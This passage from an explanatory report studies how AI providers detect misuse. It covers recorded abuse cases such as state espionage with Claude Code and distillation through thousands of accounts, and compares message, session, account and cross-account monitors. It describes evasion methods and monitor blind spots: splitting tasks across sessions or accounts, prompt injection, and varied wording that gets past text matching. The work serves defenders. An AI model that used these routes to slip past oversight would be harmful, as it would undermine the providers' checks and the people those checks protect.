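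In the first experiment, the monitors checked two models' answers to mathematics problems for errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and a Mistral model solved 26%. The e-valuator monitors caught more of the wrong answers but took longer than the simple monitors, which raised their alarms about halfway through the answer. All the methods stayed within their false-alarm limits except one version of e-valuator, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on the Mistral model.

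The other experiments looked for harmful content. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple monitors detected the most harmful outputs, catching nearly all of them. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, e-valuator had the highest detection rate, but no method reached 80%. The simple monitors were again faster on both. But the researchers measured delay only for outputs each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can seem faster than it is.

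These results don't show that a monitor can do without memory. The simple monitor compares only the latest score with its threshold, but that score already reflects earlier steps because the verifier reads everything up to that point.

The false-alarm limits in the experiments, from 5% to 50%, are also far too high for rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a 5% limit would allow about 5,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation. The guarantees hold only if the examples resemble real use, so they could fail as usage changes.

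Signal quality made a large difference. In the mathematics test, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a specialist verifier caught more than 90% of the Mistral model's wrong answers. Monitors using the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half. In the window formula, a better signal means a higher δ relative to σ, and doubling that ratio raises the best possible score as much as making the misuse last four times as long.

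## Does recorded misuse of AI models come in bursts?

Some recorded misuse comes in bursts, but much of it doesn't. Published cases include a break-in that took about three hours, weeks of research at an ordinary pace, and campaigns that sent millions of requests through thousands of accounts. A monitor works best when its window is about as long as the misuse.

Nearly all the detailed cases come from Anthropic. The company usually describes what people did with Claude, but often omits how long they did it, how many requests they sent or what first drew attention to them.

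### The September 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

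At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary first gave the speed as thousands per second, but the company corrected this the next day. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour, so the peak could have been quite short.

The whole operation lasted longer. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude then took another two to six hours to steal the contents of a database. It also kept track of the work across sessions spanning several days. The total length is unknown because Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began. Anthropic's investigation took ten days from detection, and MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, gives only the month of the campaign, September 2025.

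Anthropic writes that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. So even this machine-speed misuse seems to have come to light through continued activity rather than a single spike. Each task also looked legitimate in isolation, which favours a monitor that adds up evidence over one that judges each message separately. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the alarm depended on the number of requests or their content, or how much activity it took to trigger it.

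### Break-ins that take hours

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The fastest involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

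A different criminal, who speaks Russian, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one successful approach with small changes.

A monthly total would be a poor way to find the three-hour attack. If hourly readings are independent, a three-hour rise scores only about a fifteenth as high in a 30-day window as in a three-hour one. A four-day rise would score more than a third as high in the 30-day window as in a four-day one, so cases described as "fast" need quite different windows.

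These times show how quickly the attacks moved, but they don't measure how heavily the attackers used Claude. Anthropic gives no request counts for the attacks, so an account's burst of activity may have been smaller than the speed suggests.

Whether misuse appears as a burst also depends on what is monitored. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from their victims and used one of those keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Each break-in may have taken hours, but a monitor on that key would have had three weeks of misuse to detect, mixed with any activity by the key's owner.

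### Weeks of ordinary-looking use

Other misuse of Claude was slower. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist averaged between one and two new targets a day, although Anthropic doesn't say how evenly the work was spread.

A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. If the total were 3,000 messages in four weeks, that would be about 100 a day, which a scientist doing harmless work might also exchange. The content was also ambiguous, because the research could help people recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help someone create one.

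Some misuse is routine office work. One operation in China, probably run by a government contractor, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings that listed dissidents and foreign media as threats to stability. Anthropic took this volume as a sign of a bureaucracy at work. A burst detector would have had little to detect, because the operation did the same job every day.

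The total volume of misuse can also be small. One person in Bangladesh used a program to generate fake political news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. Anthropic linked the operation to 29 accounts and counted at least 1,500 headlines. That is about 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account.

High speed doesn't necessarily mean a burst either. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played most of the supposed singles. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the apps, an average of two per second. That average is close to the peak speed of the espionage campaign. Reading individual messages would not have helped much to detect the fraud, because the prompts looked like those of a legitimate role-playing service and the fraud was not visible within any single conversation.

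In a few slow cases, the activity changed partway through. A freelance team in Russia opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but started building software for attack drones only in mid-May. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. Comparing the ninth account's requests with its earlier ones might have revealed the change in content, even if the number of requests stayed the same. Weapon developers in Yemen went back to Claude within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, apparently because the test had failed. That timing is easy to interpret only for someone who knows about the test, since any engineer might return to a problem in the same way.

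Not every case can be sorted by length. A Russian espionage group, for example, used AI to run an automated loop that rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the loop ran.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest campaigns were attempts to copy Claude's abilities through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic prohibits rivals from distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and has not published most of its evidence for the attributions, such as technical data about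 the requests.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be about 22 a day, far fewer than the 200 requests per working day from the small web-design firm in the earlier example. A limit on each account's volume could therefore have missed many of these accounts.

There are large differences around this average, though. Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

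The accounts stood out mainly when compared with one another. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also describes variations on one harmless-looking prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. This kind of evidence can build up without a spike in any single account.

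Deciding which accounts belong together can be hard. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Averaging over the whole network would dilute the signal, as averaging over all users does.

MiniMax's campaign, one of the three, also changed suddenly. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This was a burst in use of the new model, and the total number of requests may not have changed. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day, so the shift would be suspicious only if it was larger or better coordinated than theirs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shift helped it detect the campaign.

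By September 2026, Anthropic had published more figures, including time periods for several campaigns. These make it possible to work out approximate daily rates:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one episode | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu, one pipeline | 10 days | 771,000 | 273 | 280 |
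| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |

The Zhipu rate assumes that the counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same ten days. At six exchanges a day, Moonshot's accounts would look quiet. Their content would also look normal, because according to Anthropic these were real requests from Moonshot's own customers, which the company secretly passed on to Claude. Alibaba's accounts sent more exchanges on average in one day than the February accounts sent in their entire campaigns. A monitor that watched single accounts would have had a much better chance of catching Alibaba than Moonshot.

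Alibaba's campaign was also the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. If it ran for all 92 days, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and the busiest day had less than twice that number. Overall, the campaign was closer to steady use than a burst. It would also be easy to miss in the total for all users. For a provider that handles a million requests a minute, as in the earlier example, 3 million a day is 0.2% of the traffic.

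Misuse is much easier to detect when accounts are grouped correctly. Suppose misuse raises the daily readings of 5,380 accounts by a tenth of a standard deviation each. If the readings are independent, the group's total is about 7.3 standard deviations above its expected value, but adding 500,000 innocent accounts to the group cuts this to about 0.8.

A ban can itself cause a burst. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A sudden rise in traffic from the second pool just after the first one stops could help a provider link the two. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group, instead of banning them one at a time.

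### What first drew attention

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company learns about suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It rarely says which of these first alerted it to a particular case.

| Type | Case | Length or period reported | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | ShinyHunters break-in | About 3 hours | Not stated |
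| Fast | Attacks on AI companies | About 4 days | Not stated |
| Fast and sustained | 2025 espionage campaign | Sessions over several days | Sustained activity |
| Slow | French-speaking hacktivist | A month | Not stated |
| Slow | Bird flu research | Several weeks | Not stated |
| Slow | Propaganda for a radio station | Daily output, length not stated | Outside tip |
| Spread across accounts | Dating apps | Two weeks observed | Not stated |
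| Spread across accounts | Moonshot, one episode | 10 days | Not stated |
| Spread across accounts | Alibaba | May to July | Not stated |

The September 2026 report is most informative about influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. Anthropic describes nine. It found two through outside tips and five through its own investigations. It attributes the other two to "internal detections", which could mean a burst detector, a long-run average or a classifier that reads single messages.

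Two operations that Anthropic found through outside tips show how much a provider can miss by watching only its own service. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude every day to produce propaganda for a local radio station. Most of the material looked like a local journalist's normal work. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group that founded the station. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found that operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own service.

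A third influence operation produced a clear burst, but on the public web. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic recognised as a sign of coordination. The agency could have written those articles at any time beforehand, so its use of Claude may not have come in a burst. Anthropic says it found the account through wider investigations in the region.

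Investigators discovered one biology case through a single message, rather than a burst or an average. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the application involved a military research institute, Anthropic investigated further and found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The investigators had to look at much more than the blocked request to understand what it was part of.

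In another biology case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. The account's total could easily be mistaken for an intense burst by one user. One customer took about an hour to finish the work that concerned Anthropic, an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

None of these accounts describes a sudden jump in volume as the first sign. This is weak evidence against watching for bursts, because most accounts of the fast cases don't include a first sign, and providers have good reason not to publish exactly what triggers their alerts.

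### Signs of risk in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded which techniques each account had used Claude for, then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the person behind it, how much Claude had contributed and the actual or potential harm.

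Several familiar signs of a dangerous hacker were only weakly correlated with the risk score. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each explains less than a tenth of the variation. Whether someone used the chat interface, the API or a coding agent made no significant difference.

The strongest sign was *lateral movement*, or using access to one computer to reach others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement suggests that an attacker is already inside someone's network, whereas most of the other accounts used Claude mainly to prepare, for example by writing or disguising malware.

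The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but no more than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk people are not always "the loudest or the most prolific".

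The study counted kinds of technique, not requests per minute, so its results aren't evidence against burst detection. Someone can use a single technique 10,000 times in an hour, and the company reported that the espionage group was extremely fast at its peak. The results do suggest that a monitor should pay attention to what an account is doing as well as how much. A chain of steps through a network is also easier to recognise from a whole session than from any one message.

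The study has two limitations for monitoring teams. Guru and colleagues' scoring gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, which may account for some of the link between those techniques and high scores. The study also included only accounts that had already been banned. It therefore shows which attackers look most dangerous, but a provider must first distinguish attackers from ordinary customers, including security professionals who move through networks with permission.

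The study also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link this to more people using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

### Why published cases can't give a share

Counting the fast, slow and spread-out cases would not give a reliable picture of misuse in general. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical, and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They cover a few dozen operations, while the company bans millions of accounts in half a year. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse. The 832 accounts are also a selection, because Guru and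 colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify.

The way a provider finds cases can favour long ones. Suppose 100 one-day operations and 100 thirty-day operations begin every month, evenly spaced. On any given day, about three short ones and 100 long ones are active, so investigators who follow up a tip by looking only at that day's operations will find about 30 long ones for every short one. If they instead search a full month of records, they will find about 100 short operations and 200 long ones, including those that began the month before.

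An alarm triggered by sudden activity has the opposite bias. A provider that relied on one would mostly publish cases of misuse that came in bursts, just as a regulator that looks for wide spreads mostly catches insiders who trade when spreads are wide.

The recorded length of an operation also depends partly on how soon the provider stops it. If Anthropic bans a scammer on the first day, the record shows a much shorter operation than if nobody had noticed the same scam for a month. An operation may also continue after a ban. After Anthropic removed the accounts linked to the chikungunya research in May 2026, the platform's operator was back within days. A record that treated the two periods separately would show two short operations instead of one long one.

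A provider that finds or reports little misuse doesn't necessarily have less of it. Martin notes that OpenAI's reports lack the in-depth analysis of Anthropic's similar ones. He also quotes David Agranovich, who founded the team at Meta that disrupts such operations and now works at Google. Agranovich warned that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing them if nobody encourages or requires it.

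One part of the September 2026 report comes closer to a representative sample. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. The search covered a narrow group of users, and Anthropic didn't publish how long each effort lasted or how its requests were spread over time. To estimate what share of misuse comes in bursts, a provider would have to review a random sample of accounts, whether or not they had set off an alarm, and record those details.

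## How well do monitors of messages, sessions, accounts and populations perform?

Published cases rarely include what led to detection, so most evidence about how well monitors work comes from tests in which researchers already know which activity is harmful. Monitors with more memory usually catch more misuse in these tests, because many harmful steps look ordinary without the steps before them. But depending on the test, a catch can mean flagging a single passage, a whole session, a user or a week of traffic, so a 93% catch rate in one test isn't necessarily better than 75% in another. Catch rates are fairly compared only between monitors tested on the same data with similar false-alarm rates.

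### Scoring every token

Anthropic runs several classifiers at once on live conversations, each a version of Claude that checks for one kind of violation. A second language model can be an accurate monitor, but running it at every step is slow and expensive. An *activation probe* is a cheaper alternative. It is a small classifier that estimates whether something harmful is happening from the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that model already computes as it processes each token.

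*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, for hacking-related misuse. For every token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, updates a running record of the conversation and produces a harm score. It raises an alarm as soon as the score passes a threshold, even in the middle of a request.

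The test used 6,282 recorded agent sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. A language-model judge had split each session into chunks, each a request, an action or an explanation, and labelled most of the chunks harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set raised an alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test. Kimi K3, a language model that read each finished chunk along with the text before it, caught 72.7%.

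The probe and Kimi performed almost equally well on whole sessions. The probe flagged 94.1% of sessions that contained any harm and Kimi flagged 92.6%, while both flagged between 5% and 6% of harmless sessions. The probe's advantage at this setting is therefore in locating harm within a session. This helps a provider that wants to block one action and let the rest of the session continue, but matters less to one that only wants to choose sessions to review. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe also did better on whole sessions, catching 80% against Kimi's 65%.

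The probe flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi did, 10.8% against 7.2%, but it performed better than Kimi at equal false-alarm rates. Most of its false alarms on chunks were in harmful sessions, where it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in sessions with no harm. Some of these may not have been mistakes, since the researchers checked a sample and found many that seemed harmful. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on about a million chunks labelled in the same way as the test, while Kimi had only a written policy to follow.

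A simpler probe with no memory of earlier tokens caught 83.3% of harmful chunks and 92.7% of harmful sessions. Memory therefore added ten percentage points for chunks but hardly any for sessions. This comparison understates how much context matters, because the activations at each token already reflect the text before it.

Even a probe that checks every token can raise the alarm late. In 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk. It came before that chunk in 10% of sessions and after it in 28%, and the other 6% never triggered an alarm.

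### False alarms in long sessions

A monitor that checks every token is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer session. Suppose innocent text triggers a false alarm once every 10 million tokens on average. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.2% in a session of 19,000 tokens and nearly 10% in a session of a million.

Alfano and colleagues tested this on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 of them (0.56%). Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, it flagged a smaller share than the probe without memory did. Three language models that judged each session as a whole flagged fewer sessions than any probe: none, one and three. These models had their own thresholds, and because the test contained no harmful sessions, it doesn't show how much misuse they would have missed.

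Language models also did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions, the probe's 1% setting caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. When misuse is rare, seven times as many false alarms is a lot to accept for catching five more of every hundred harmful requests.

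A threshold can also work better on one kind of traffic than another. With the same settings, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions that the researchers had generated and 6.9% of those from real deployments. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) also found a trade-off between misses and false alarms when it tested 22 language models as monitors of AI misbehaviour. Most of the models that missed less raised more false alarms.

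Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Alarms that come too early

In most tests, a monitor can get credit for flagging a harmful session at any point. Pramod and colleagues instead test whether the first alarm falls inside a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when the agent takes the action that achieves the overall goal. In their password-theft example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68.

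Their benchmark has about 6,200 conversations, covering prompt injection and *decomposition*, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The harm window typically lasts ten messages for decomposition and two for injection. The table shows results for four monitors that all used the language model Gemma 4, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: caught in window | Injection: caught | Injection: caught in window |
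|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything and judges the tasks' overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged overall intent caught the most decomposition attacks, but it ranked last when only timely alarms counted. It was also useless against injection, because it reacted to hidden instructions even when the agent ignored them.

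The monitors in the first and third rows both judge the agent's action, so comparing them shows the effect of reading the whole conversation. Detection rose from 78% to 94% for decomposition and from 82% to nearly 100% for injection. An email that an agent sends because of a hidden instruction may look ordinary to a monitor without access to the user's request.

Nearly all the alarms outside the window were early, and many came while the agent was preparing for the harmful step. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms, and in all but one, something harmful had already appeared in the conversation. An early alarm is a serious fault if it shuts down the agent, but may be useful if it only prompts a person to watch the session. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the monitors' timely detection by 14 to 27 percentage points and did not change their ranking.

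The timely rates are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test cases. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered Gemma's rates for decomposition by about 12 points on average.

Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. The researchers copied the harmful conversations and changed them so that the agent declined to take the first harmful step. With most models, even monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A provider might still want to know about a user who made such a request, but an alarm meant to stop the agent would be unnecessary because the agent had already refused.

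Finding harm is easier with the whole record available. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read complete conversations among several AI agents and, in 2,516 of 2,520 cases, identified exactly the harmful messages that researchers had planted. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 cases it answered but refused the other 741. Every conversation contained planted messages, so the results don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms on harmless ones. The results suggest that the newest models can be excellent at finding harmful messages after the fact, which is a different task from raising an alarm in time.

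### Remembering a user's earlier requests

Any user can start a new session, and neither the model nor a monitor that judges each session separately will have any memory of the earlier ones. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine AI models on the same harmful tasks. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the whole task was in one message, 26% when it was spread over a conversation and 37% when it was spread over separate sessions. Most of the difference seems to come from the models refusing less often when they could see less of the task.

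*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that remember a user's earlier requests. The harmful examples were fragments of questions that well-protected models refuse to answer, and the harmless ones were fragments of questions on similar subjects that those models answer. The paper measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

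Without special training, a safety classifier called Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.60 on single requests, barely better than guessing. Training it on examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests and tried two kinds of memory:

- A *rolling window* kept the most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It worked well when around half of a user's requests were harmful, but failed when there were many harmless requests in between, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the window.
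- A *buffer* kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history, however old they were. A language model then read them together and decided whether the user was harmful.

The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 when the small trained classifier was the final judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when a larger model was. The buffer's benefit therefore depended heavily on how well the final judge could interpret the stored information.

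The buffer keeps a user's 30 worst requests regardless of when they arrived, so it doesn't detect bursts, and harmless requests don't dilute it as they would an average. Even so, false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history. One likely reason is that innocent users who send 400 requests also have more chances to send 30 that look bad.

Isak and Dressman's Magnet keeps a list of what a user has obtained. Experts first write down the components of one kind of attack. For phishing, which uses fake messages and web pages to steal passwords, these might include an email template and a copy of a login page. After each session, a language model reads the AI's replies and marks which components they supplied. Magnet combines the marks from all the user's sessions and raises an alarm when the user has enough components. A component stays on the list no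 matter how many harmless sessions follow, and obtaining it again doesn't add to the count.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on a balanced set of 336 cases, and all three used the same language model. They report percentages, which match the following counts if half the cases were harmful:

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 75 of 168 (45%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) |
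| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 of 168 (72%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |

Monitoring across sessions caught about 50 more cases but also raised a few more false alarms. Magnet caught only five more cases than the other monitor with memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Magnet's detection rate was steadier when the researchers filled the history with repeated material, staying between 62% and 73% while the other monitor's ranged from 43% to 71%.

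A false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still produce 36,000 alarms for every million innocent users. The test covered only two kinds of harm, and each attacker used a single account. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components.

Anthropic's method of summarizing a user's interactions, which Sumers and colleagues describe, can flag harms that its instructions don't mention, as it did with attempts to buy materials for explosives. Human reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These figures show that the summaries are reliable, but Sumers and colleagues don't report how much misuse the method catches or how often it flags innocent users.

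### Spikes in cost

All of these monitors depend on content. A rule from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses only cost. Companies can send their employees' and agents' AI requests through Cloudflare's gateway, which learns how much each account usually spends. Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, explain that a session triggers an alert if it meets two conditions:

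- It costs more than twice the account's own 95th percentile for the past 30 days, the level that only one in twenty of its sessions exceeds.
- It costs more than the 99th percentile for the whole company, which was $200 in Cloudflare's own traffic.

This is almost purely a burst rule, because it compares one session with the account's recent history and ignores what the session was about. The first condition avoids alerts about people who always spend a lot, and the second avoids alerts about trivial amounts.

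The second condition, a $200 minimum, also excludes many real changes. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly has a $50 session, which a fixed limit could miss. Their rule would miss it too, because $50 is below the minimum. The 300-request break-in at the small web-design firm would trigger an alert only if the requests cost more than 67 cents each on average.

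The rule also stops triggering alerts when a change lasts. Suppose an account has 100 sessions a month that each cost up to $50, then starts having $400 sessions. The first few trigger alerts. Once about six of the last 100 sessions have cost $400, the 95th percentile rises to $400, and a session has to cost more than $800 to trigger another alert. At three or four sessions a day, the account reaches that point in about two days.

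Lu and colleagues say that a sudden change is often the first visible sign of a stolen password or an agent that has gone wrong, but they present no such cases. They chose the thresholds from the spread of costs in Cloudflare's own traffic and did not test them on known misuse, so the rule has no published detection or false-alarm rate. They do show that the rule produces a short list, since by definition only about 1% of sessions cost more than the company's 99th percentile.

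Many of the sessions on that list will probably be innocent, since ordinary use is bursty too, as Nixon and colleagues found. Cloudflare's system leaves it to an administrator to find out what happened, and doesn't block anyone or determine their intentions. The company is working on sorting requests by subject, so the administrator could see whether an engineer spent an expensive session on coding or on something they had never done before.

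### Patterns across many accounts

*Clio*, which Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns in conversations from many accounts. A language model summarizes each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model labels each group. When Anthropic uses the tool for safety work, authorized staff can trace a suspicious group to the accounts behind it.

Clio revealed several kinds of coordinated abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts working together asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In several of these schemes, the accounts varied their wording enough to get past simple text matching.

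These cases don't show how much Clio misses, because nobody knows how many such schemes there were. Clio also can't find an isolated example of extreme misuse, since it needs many similar conversations to form a group. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts in a suspicious group, because some may be innocent.

Clio was also useful for checking other monitors. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each group of conversations with a language model's ratings of how worrying the same conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged groups of requests for help with job applications, security-related programming and Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. An average over a group can therefore reveal a classifier's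 errors even when the average can't identify an attacker.

Clio groups conversations after they have taken place. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a later system that groups requests as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then adds the request to the most similar group of earlier requests, which can come from any account. When the most suspicious requests in a group have a high enough combined score, a language model reads them together and decides whether they are parts of one attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step and go through with almost no extra delay.

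The researchers tested the system on hacking exercises that one AI model divided among others, as if each were working from a separate account. They hid these attacks in ordinary traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75% | 2.7% |
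| 10 | Groups across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Groups across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Grouping helped at both levels, but the system still missed a third of the attacks when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, and real misuse is far rarer than that.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the system. It became more likely to flag their requests as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the chance of a flag rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Apparently, once the monitor had enough context to interpret a request, more history from the same conversation added little, while similar attempts in other conversations provided new evidence. The designers had not expected this to also make the system useful against people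 who kept trying slight variations of the same trick.

### One week of evidence or several

No published test appears to compare burst features with long-run averages on the same accounts. Studies of messages, sessions and accounts vary how much context a monitor has, but a monitor can use context to recognise a series of steps without averaging anything. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) comes closest, by testing whether a monitor should act on one week of evidence or wait for several.

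Khilar inserted distillation campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts, into a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each account sent about as many requests as a typical user, so request volume did not distinguish it from ordinary accounts. Every week, the main monitors looked for a group of accounts whose topics were unusual in a similar way, and compared it with groups that had occurred naturally in earlier weeks.

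Khilar designed the monitors using one set of weeks and tested the finished monitors on 17 later weeks. In the design weeks, one monitor caught a campaign of mathematics questions 93% of the time, with false alarms in 0.7% of innocent weeks. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught it at most 1% of the time. In the later weeks, three group monitors caught the mathematics campaign 86% to 100% of the time, with false alarms in just under 2% of innocent weeks. A monitor that counted requests on each topic caught it 61% of the time, with a similar false-alarm rate. When half of the campaign's requests were ordinary, the best group monitor caught it 57% of the time, the topic counter caught it 37% of the time, and the other two group monitors never caught it.

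Khilar applied two alarm rules to the weekly scores. A *weekly rule* raises an alarm the first time a week's score passes the threshold. A *cumulative rule* adds up evidence from week to week and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With one of the group monitors, the weekly rule typically caught the mathematics campaign in the first week, and the cumulative rule typically caught it in the third. But the weekly rule's false alarm rate of 1.8% a week accumulated, so it raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs with no campaign.

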